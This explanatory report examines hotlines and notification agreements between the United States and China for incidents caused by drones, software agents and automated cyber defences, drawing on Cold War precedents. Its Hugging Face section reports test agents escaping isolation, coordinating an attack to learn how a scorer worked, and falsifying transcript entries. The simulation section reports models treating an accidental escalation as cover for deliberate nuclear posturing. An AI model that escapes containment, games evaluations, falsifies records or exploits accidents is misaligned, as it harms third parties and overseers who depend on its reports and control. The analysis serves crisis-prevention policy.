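# Lines of communication between rival states for incidents caused by autonomous systems

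## Hotlines, notifications and the systems they would cover

Lines of communication between rival states are agreed channels that governments can use to reach each other when something goes wrong. Some link heads of government, while others link armed forces or technical offices. They are meant to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In recent years experts, most of them writing about the United States and China, have proposed such lines for incidents in which a drone, a software agent or an automated cyber defence does something its owner did not intend. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set one up.

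Suppose an unmanned American patrol boat in the South China Sea loses contact with its operators and keeps going, toward a group of Chinese warships. The operators know that nobody ordered the approach, but the Chinese commander knows only that a possibly armed boat is closing in, and may have minutes to respond. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes much the same scenario and suggests that the US military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart that the system's behavior is unintended. The message has to arrive in time, and the recipient needs some reason to believe it.

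Malfunctions of this kind already occur in tests. In 2025, a US Navy drone boat stalled off the California coast, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters reporting carried in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. Some weeks earlier, another autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat ahead of it. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of software failure and human error. Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026) reported that the Navy expects to have more than 30 medium unmanned vessels by 2030, up from about four in April 2026, plus thousands of smaller ones. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) covered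 a first deployment in October.

### Terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. "Unmanned" is a broader term, since a boat with no crew may still have a pilot on shore. Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, whereas the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), American experts also distinguish autonomy from automation, which covers narrower tasks. A vehicle may find its own way through a complicated environment while automated subsystems hold its route or avoid obstacles.

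Armed forces also describe autonomous systems by how closely a person supervises them. A person "in the loop" approves or vetoes every significant action, and a person "on the loop" watches and steps in only when necessary. Breaking Defense (2026) found that people in the field still use these terms ambiguously, so a warning that "our autonomous vessel has malfunctioned" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the reader.

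An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Proposals differ in which systems they cover. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* covers military platforms, and traces a crisis either to a technical failure or to a government's use of the system, including accidental and unauthorized use. Ruhl would also cover civilian AI models.

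A hotline is a standing direct link, by voice or text, that governments or armed forces keep for urgent messages. A notification is a message telling another state that an incident has happened or may affect it. States can send one over a hotline or through an embassy or naval attaché, and it creates no duty beyond what the two sides have agreed. Both are confidence-building measures, which are often voluntary and lower the risk of rivals misreading each other without limiting their weapons.

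### Three US-Soviet agreements

Most proposals for an AI channel borrow from agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed between 1963 and 1972. The first agreement was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to nuclear war and their leaders had to negotiate by telegram.

On 26 October 1962 a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and marked its telegram 7 p.m. (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). A note in another edition of the telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), says that the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the letter was delivered. Jack Matlock, a former US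 ambassador to Moscow, recalled in The World's *US Russia hotline celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013) that translation alone could take about two hours, after which staff had to check the text, copy it onto a telegraph form and key it in again in the code room. Soviet communications were no better. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph messenger and, as Ruhl relates, could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. On 28 October Kennedy replied to a Soviet broadcast because the official text had not reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

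In December 1962, American diplomats circulated a working paper on accidental war. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes its warning that "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response", and notes its concern that one side could mistake the other's accidents or unauthorized acts for deliberate ones. The patrol boat example raises the same problem. Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June, and the hotline opened on 30 August.

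The original Moscow–Washington hotline consisted of teleprinters at each end, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so messages were sent without waiting for translation, and the recipient's translators worked from the original wording. Each government agreed to keep the link running on its territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

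The red telephone shown in films never existed, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* points out. The hotline's designers deliberately chose text. According to Matlock, writing takes some of the emotion out of an exchange when tempers might flare. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, add that a written message gives the recipient time to read carefully before responding. Later upgrades added satellites, then fax, and in 2008 email.

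The hotline was first used seriously during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. Hal Saunders, who advised President Lyndon Johnson on the Middle East, remembered answering the first Soviet message within an hour. The two leaders exchanged twenty messages, not all of them calming. Premier Alexei Kosygin used the link to warn of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson ordered the US 6th Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on what leaders choose to send through it.

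The 1963 memorandum reserved the link for emergencies but did not specify which events a government had to report. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, filled part of that gap. The two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Where there was a risk of nuclear war, the governments also had to notify each other if missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Each side also promised to notify the other before launching missiles beyond its own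 territory in the other's direction.

The wording is looser for other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each government must act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and it *may* inform the other or ask for information when it thinks this is warranted. Urgent messages are to go mainly over the hotline. Anyone drafting an AI version also has to decide which events a government must report and which it may report, and this is harder because AI incidents have no threshold as clear as a nuclear detonation.

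The third model concerns everyday conduct. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, including through close passes by low-flying aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships and mock attacks (Pedrozo 2012). The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Under its main rules, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ships stay out of the other side's formations and surveillance ships keep a safe distance. Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects toward the other side's ships or light up their bridges. Each navy generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through naval attachés in their capitals,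 and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

The naval historian David Winkler gives the annual meetings much of the credit. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of a series of incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that American officials considered postponing that year's meeting until a Pentagon legal adviser argued that it was the right forum for seeking redress. The delegation went to Moscow in May. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The US also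 changed the way its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Pedrozo's judgement that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years is too generous, given the *Harlan County* episode. Lehman's 1985 claim that incidents were far fewer than in the 1960s and early 1970s is easier to accept. Other governments evidently saw value in the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members that signed their own versions with Moscow.

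### Existing lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have built up a collection of their own since 1998. The dates below follow Freeman and McFarland.

| Date | Arrangement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Consultations between the defence ministries on safety at sea |
| April 1998 | Leaders' telephone link | Rapid, direct conversation between the two leaders |
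| February 2008 | Defense Telephone Link (DTL) | Calls between the defence ministries for crisis management and confidence building, with video since 2015 |
| 2014 | Memorandum on notification of major military activities | Mutual notice of such activities, with the DTL as a route |
| 2014 | Memorandum on rules of behavior | Safe conduct when ships or aircraft meet |
| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Contact about cybercrime and related issues |
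| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Talks on how to communicate in a crisis |

Only the leaders' link, the DTL and the cybercrime hotline let an official call the other side in an emergency. The maritime agreement and the working group provide for meetings. According to FAS, the agreement's full title refers to a "consultation mechanism". The 2014 memoranda resemble the Soviet-era agreements on notification and conduct at sea, but neither memorandum is binding.

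The DTL is the obvious candidate for the runaway patrol boat, since the matter is military and urgent. But none of the seven arrangements is expressly about AI incidents, and Beijing has often left crisis calls unanswered. Ruhl's proposal allows for either a dedicated channel or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing links.

### When a machine causes the incident

Speed is the most obvious difference. In 1967 an answer within an hour was an achievement. An industry representative at the Philippine exercise told the Army that information from autonomous boats had cut a commander's decision-making "from hours to seconds". This is a sales claim, but it describes what armed forces are buying. Ruhl cites Chinese writers on a "battlefield singularity" and Western ones on "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Sisson adds that a state may respond to a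 malfunction with its own AI-enabled platforms, which can also malfunction. A written message between capitals will probably not stop such an exchange once it has begun, but the message could still affect what people decide next.

An autonomous system may also do something that nobody ordered and nobody can yet explain. The 1971 agreement covered accidents and unauthorized acts, but the Incidents at Sea reviews worked because an admiral could go home and tell crews to stop, whereas a software fault has to be diagnosed before it can be fixed. The technical failures Sisson lists include errors in an AI model that engineers cannot identify, as well as signal distortion from natural causes. The boat's owner may therefore be able to say truthfully in its first message that the approach was unintended, but not why it happened or whether the next boat will do the same.

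A company may hold part of the explanation for an incident. The boats that collided off California came from two rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, and a third firm, L3Harris, supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels in the programme. States have even less control over AI systems outside the armed forces. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), R. David Edelman observes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is fundamentally a private-sector invention on which no state has a monopoly. Ruhl imagines China learning that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced system that is now gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Beijing might want to call Washington about it, though neither government would own the system or be able to switch it off.

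Autonomy is harder to observe than missiles or warships because it lies in the software. Colin Kahl, responding to Sisson, says that AI software with military uses is likely to sit in civilian as well as military networks, and that even among military platforms it is extremely difficult to tell from outside which drones or satellites run on AI. The Chinese commander watching the patrol boat cannot see whether a program or a person is steering. A state that had ordered the approach could falsely blame the software, and a state that blamed the software truthfully would have trouble proving it.

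### Track II dialogues

Many of the ideas for handling these problems come from Track II dialogues, which are regular unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often including former officials. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. Edelman, who takes part, says it depends on mutual interest rather than trust. Participants can explore ideas at greater length than serving officials have time for. Governments keep "total deniability" about the results and can adopt all of a proposal, use part of it or ignore it.

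Some of the work is very basic, such as the separate glossaries of AI terms that the two teams wrote so that each could see exactly what the other meant. Track II can also carry messages. Freeman and McFarland partly credit it with bringing Chinese fears of an American attack to the Pentagon's attention in 2020. The American and Chinese participants have arrived at similar proposals on AI incidents. Kahl suggests standard communication procedures for when AI-enabled military platforms cause unintended effects. Sun Chenghao, from the Chinese side, wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a genuine system failure from a hostile act.

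## What could go wrong in power grids, computer networks and armed forces

Sisson, an American participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases. The crisis starts with initiation, when an AI-enabled system fails or a government, knowingly or not, uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. In the action phase, the system does something that another state can observe. The effect is the resulting harm to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the harmed state tries to limit the damage, and may also fight the military it holds responsible or retaliate otherwise. Its response can set off another round of the crisis.

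Sisson lists seven ways for a crisis to begin. Three are technical failures: an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot (Sisson puts malicious AI here), and a signal distorted by natural causes. The other four are acts by governments. A government may disrupt another state's system, for instance by flooding it or corrupting its data, or it may destroy the system by cyber or physical means. Sisson counts intentional acts of each kind separately from accidental or unauthorized ones.

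The affected state sees only the action and its effect, while the state that owns the system may know which of the seven causes applies, or can at least rule some out. An incident call is mainly for sharing that knowledge before the affected state responds.

Nobody can yet say how likely such a crisis is. Risk is usually calculated as probability multiplied by seriousness, but Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any one AI-powered military crisis, or even of a broad category of them. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, attributes this to a lack of data on real AI failures in military settings. Instead of estimating probability, governments could count the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system, although this would miss unforeseen ones. They could also start with the systems closest to deployment, but Sun thinks this might miss an immature technology that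 advances suddenly. The scenarios below are therefore given without probabilities. They also extend Sisson's model, which concerns military platforms, to power companies and AI laboratories.

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of an American power operator. No official in Beijing ordered this or knows about it, and the company may not have noticed either, so nobody in China has a reason to call anyone in the initiation phase.

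The action phase begins when the operator's security staff find an intruder. They can see some of the machines it has entered, but not who sent it or what it is looking for, and they may not realize that it is an AI system. It may not have had any effect yet. If the agent changes a setting on the equipment that controls the power supply, it could cause a blackout, and the agent's owner might first hear about it on the news.

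Washington then has to decide what the intrusion is for, and it already has an explanation for Chinese intruders in the power system. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI warned about a hacking group that American officials call Volt Typhoon and say works for the Chinese state. Drawing on their own investigations of break-ins, the agencies assessed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were seeking to "pre-position themselves" for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict (CISA, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, 2024).

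Volt Typhoon's targets included energy, utilities, communications and transportation, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA-led Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks Backed by China*. OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers 'Pre-Positioning' for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reported that the group had gone undetected in some networks for more than five years. A statement on the Transportation Security Administration's website (TSA, 2024) described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to preparing for possible attacks. CISA quotes the US intelligence community's view that a strike on infrastructure and military assets would aim to deter American military action by impeding decisions in Washington, spreading panic and interfering with the deployment of US forces.

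These are American assessments of Chinese intentions, but an American official would have them in mind on hearing of a new intrusion, which makes it hard for a stray agent to look harmless. A hacker preparing for a future war has reason to stay quiet, and The Record quotes the agencies' view that Volt Typhoon mainly collects information for later actions "with physical impacts". An agent that moves through the operator's network reading files would fit that description. China could truthfully say that the agent had done no damage, but this would do little to settle the matter. The same intrusion would look worse during a confrontation over Taiwan, because that is when the agencies expect hackers to use such access.

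An exercise at RAND, an American research organization, suggests that much depends on how officials explain an incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell the players who was behind it. One week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

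Before the players knew the cause, they considered how the United States should respond to each possible culprit. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would have wanted China in an international coalition. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they would have needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. The players thought it very difficult to mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. A wrong guess could therefore turn the United States against a government whose help it needed.

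Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players toward more aggressive responses. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. The exercise is better evidence of how the players reasoned than of what a president would order. About two-thirds of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the deaths in Los Angeles made the case far more severe than a quiet intrusion.

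### Automated defences and the Hugging Face break-in

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries about a crisis in which defensive programs on both sides take most of the actions. The scenario, described in the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times, begins when one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

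In a hypothetical case, an American defensive program detects odd traffic from a Chinese military network. It cannot determine whether the traffic is an attack, a routine scan or the work of a badly configured machine, and it disables the server that sent the traffic. A Chinese program detects the loss of the server and strikes back at the American network. By the time analysts in either country look at the records, both sides have been affected and have responded. The American record starts with suspicious traffic and the Chinese one with a disabled server, so both can be accurate even though each shows the other side moving first.

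The risk depends largely on what the defences are allowed to do outside their own networks. A program that only blocks incoming traffic is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack, but one that disables foreign machines can start the loop on its own. Jiang's scenario is still imaginary, but its main elements exist. Software, including cyber weapons, has already gone further than its makers intended. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) gives the example of Stuxnet, which in 2010 spread far beyond its target in Iran's nuclear programme.

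The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a much closer precedent for an attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of agents in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. Some of the agents got out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July.

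The agents were apparently trying to get a passing test score. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for another way to pass. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. In their recorded reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks. A government that found hundreds of coordinated intruders in its systems would be unlikely to guess that they were trying to pass a test.

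Hugging Face worked out what was happening before OpenAI did. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network only on 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the main intrusion began. It made the connection partly by luck. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already done so.

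Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the company found that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. It shut that part down, made some changes and resumed testing on 7 July. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later.

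It was hard to establish what the agents had done, even afterwards. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them very long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, although the falsifications METR found were small tests. An owner trying to explain an incident to a rival government within an hour would know far less, and could not fully trust its own records.

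The companies had advantages that rival governments would lack. Neither had reason to suspect the other of preparing for war, and they could talk freely once they were in contact. Hugging Face's automated defences also did not attack OpenAI in return, which would have set off Jiang's loop. No foreign government had to interpret the break-in, although an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal the month before. If two states discovered an incident in the same order, a channel only for owners reporting their own accidents would go unused for a week, and the first useful message might instead be a question from the victim.

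### A lost swarm and a nuclear command network

The military scenario is a variant of the runaway patrol boat. In Ruhl's version, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. Its operators know that the connection has failed, but they may not know whether the cause is a software fault, the weather or Chinese jamming. As Sisson describes it, the Americans could be unsure whether the failure was technical or an intentional disruption by the Chinese government.

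In the action phase, a Chinese crew sees an American drone leave its group and come closer. Existing maritime agreements offer limited help because, according to Breaking Defense, they either require precautions that an unmanned vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts, or cover only vessels and aircraft with crews. The encounter might end in a near miss, a collision or Chinese gunfire destroying the drone. If the drone were destroyed, Washington would have to decide how to respond while still investigating why it had strayed.

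Losing contact with a drone is a poor reason by itself for the United States to call Beijing. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. Armed forces want autonomous systems partly because such systems can work in those conditions. If the United States sent a warning every time a drone lost contact, Chinese officers would soon stop paying attention. There is a stronger case for a warning when the drone is also heading for a Chinese ship.

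Having a human operator does not remove the danger of accidents. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were "in the loop" both times, but CNAS argues that automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Because the aircraft were friendly, commanders could settle the matter among themselves. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival, its government would have had to decide whether to believe the US explanation.

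Interference with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would leave the least room for error. NC3 comprises the sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. For example, an autonomous American military agent sent to explore a Chinese communications network might go further than its operators intended, and they might not know it had. If officers in Beijing then saw a satellite link fail, they would have to consider whether someone was cutting their communications before a strike.

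This could happen even if the agent did not target nuclear forces. Sun points out that some satellite channels, missiles and bombers serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Interference with a link that the Americans regard as conventional could therefore affect China's control of its nuclear weapons. Experts told Reuters that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Sisson adds that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might struggle to tell any of these from an attack that a government had ordered. This scenario is imaginary, but it comes closest to the fears of accidental war that led to the original hotline.

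### Wargames and simulations

With so few real cases, researchers have used games to study what people and machines might do. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, is an early example. It drew on a wargame about a conventional conflict involving both people and autonomous systems. Players used the level of autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

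Deterrence depends on each side understanding the other's signals. The RAND team also expected machines to be worse than people at this, especially when an opponent was trying to de-escalate. A commander might slow a ship or hold fire to show restraint, but the other side's autonomous system might treat the pause as an opportunity. In that case, a message between capitals would help only after somebody had changed the system's instructions.

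The team called its report exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the value of a wargame, particularly one played only once or twice, lies as much in how and why players decide as in what they decide. The 2020 game shows one way that fast systems can cause escalation, but it does not measure how often they would. It also predates the AI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

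Later researchers used language models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional US-China crisis in which an automatic weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Summarizing that work in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) notes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the designers framed the scenario.

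Payne's own simulation included accidents. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorized act. Only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident.

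Such accidents occurred in 86% of the matches. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen an action that was already extreme, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. At least one side made nuclear threats in every match. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

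In their written reasoning, some of the models described an accident as an advantage. In one match, Claude wrote that its accidental escalation "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", because the opponent did not know that it was accidental. In another, GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident might make it seem unpredictable to its rival. A human government could see the same advantage and keep quiet about a malfunction that had frightened its opponent, so owners may not always want to call, even when they know what happened.

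These results cover three models under one set of rules, and 21 matches are too few to give reliable rates for particular situations. The results also depended heavily on the setting. GPT-5.2 won none of its matches against the other models without a deadline but 75% of those with one, in which it was much more willing to escalate. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of such escalation is unknown. The simulations are a reason for caution about letting AI systems advise leaders in a crisis, but they do not predict how Chinese or American officials would respond to an accident.

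### Which incidents leave time for a call

A call can help only if someone knows enough to make it and the other side has not yet committed to a course of action. The times in the table are rough estimates for the scenarios above.

| Incident | Time before people must decide | What a call could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a power network, no blackout | Days | Let the victim ask questions and the owner look for the agent |
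| Agent causes a blackout | Hours | Report that the cause is under investigation and offer help |
| Automated defences attack each other | Seconds for the first exchange, hours for further retaliation | Arrive too late for the first exchange, but discourage the next |
| Stray drone nears a ship | Minutes, sometimes longer | Warn the crew, if the message reaches the ship |
| Interference with NC3 | Minutes | Help only if someone with authority answers at once |

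A call between governments is most likely to help with an incident in a power grid, provided that there is no blackout and the two governments are not already in a crisis. Both can investigate while they talk, and the owner of the autonomous system may be able to stop it. A call is less likely to help with a stray drone at sea, because the defence ministries would still have to pass the information to a ship's captain. A direct radio warning to the ship would probably do more good than a call between the ministries.

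In Jiang's scenario, once people take over, a government could use the channel to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The channel's usefulness is most doubtful in the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) case, because the owner may have only a few minutes to discover the mistake, contact the other side and persuade it. The owner of the Hugging Face agents took more than a week to discover their mistake.

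In some cases only a technical way of stopping the system would help. In Red Horizon, a simulation described by Harvard's Davis Center, participants faced a nuclear-armed AI and could not recall missiles after launch. With forty seconds left, one participant asked, "How do we signal that this is an error?" Their computer specialist had to shut down the systems around the world one by one.

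## What experts have proposed and what governments have agreed

Experts have proposed about half a dozen designs for an incident channel. The designs differ in who would run the line, which incidents would count, what officials would tell each other, and whether a government would have to call. Experts disagree most sharply over whether soldiers or civilians should answer. The public statements on the US-China channel agreed in September 2026 leave all these questions open.

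### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

The idea of an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement dates from early 2021. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described it that January in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). According to Ruhl, the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, suggested an agreement of the same name. Both proposals took the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as their model. Scharre said in a discussion published by CNAS (2021) that the commission's final report, released in March 2021, had a chapter on the risks of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

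Besides malfunctions, Horowitz and Scharre worried that an autonomous vessel could work exactly as designed and still do something its commander would never have wanted. A captain told to defend the country's territorial claims without starting a war will work out what that means when a foreign ship comes too close, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming. Today's AI models are much better at following loose instructions than those of 2021, but a commander still cannot foresee every situation a vessel will meet. An agreement that covered only malfunctions would miss incidents in which the vessel worked as designed.

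They took as their precedent maritime prize law, which European states developed most fully between the 15th and 19th centuries. Warships and privateers had to act largely on their own at sea, so the law set rules in advance for which ships captains could attack, how they had to mark their own, when they could seize cargo and how they had to treat crews. An autonomous incidents agreement would do something similar for machines, especially at sea and in the air.

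Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. A Chinese officer cannot inspect the code of an American drone boat but can see whether it keeps its distance. Horowitz and Scharre also hoped for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. The rule that armies must accept surrender works this way, because an army that kills people who surrender gives its enemy a reason to fight to the death. Each state could announce, without waiting for an agreement, that its autonomous vessels will never fire first but will return fire. Other states would then have little reason to shoot at one unless they wanted a war.

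Communication has a supporting role in this design. States would share information about autonomous systems they might send into disputed areas. Their armed forces would consult each other when questions came up, possibly over a hotline during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre wanted written rules so that everyone knew what to expect, but did not think the agreement had to be legally binding.

Experts have also considered marking vessels with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. This would help a Chinese commander who cannot tell whether a person is steering. But a state would need a reason to mark its vessels truthfully, and even operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems would do. A ban on autonomous systems in certain areas would be hardest to agree on where it mattered most, because a state that kept its vessels out might seem to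 weaken its territorial claim.

There are historical reasons for caution. In the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledge that air and naval incidents between American and Chinese forces continued after the agreements of 1998 and 2014. Still, in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), called for confidence-building measures that included military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Later publications that take up the approach include CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

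An agreement of this kind would be most useful for a stray patrol boat, whose course anyone nearby can see. It would be of little use for a software agent in a power network, because there is no visible conduct to regulate until someone finds the agent.

### Hotlines, definitions and red lines

Ruhl proposes an AI hotline and an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, based on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. Just as the 1971 agreement covered missile launches, the AI version could require notice of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These notices would reveal much more than an accident report, because they would tell a government's main competitor how fast its laboratories and armed forces were advancing. Ruhl cites a US executive order that made companies notify their own government, but such reports do not disclose anything to China. The hotline could work without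 the notice requirements and would probably be easier to negotiate without them. Ruhl, who manages a fund that paid for CNAS research on an incidents agreement, also hopes that a hotline would get the United States and China into the habit of talking in a crisis.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, proposes eight smaller measures in the collection of essays that opens with Sisson's model of a crisis. Under some of these, the two countries would prepare by drawing up a common classification of failures and incidents and agreeing on what counts as accidental, unauthorized or intentional disruption of a system. They would also exchange testing principles and documents, but not code, and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems.

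During an incident, Kahl wants the two countries to use standard communication procedures and agreed ways to authenticate text and voice messages, since somebody could now fake a call from a defence minister. Finally, he suggests that they pledge to require a person to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters between their armed forces, and not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3, the systems that control nuclear weapons.

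Kahl calls these "no-regrets" measures, and most would cost little. The definitions may matter more than they seem to. If an American defensive program disabled a Chinese server, the American caller could report an accidental disruption, a type of event both sides had already defined, and the Chinese officer would have a procedure for it. Kahl worries most that the openness needed to build confidence could reveal vulnerabilities or help the other side's spies. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao proposes more openness, with advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations.

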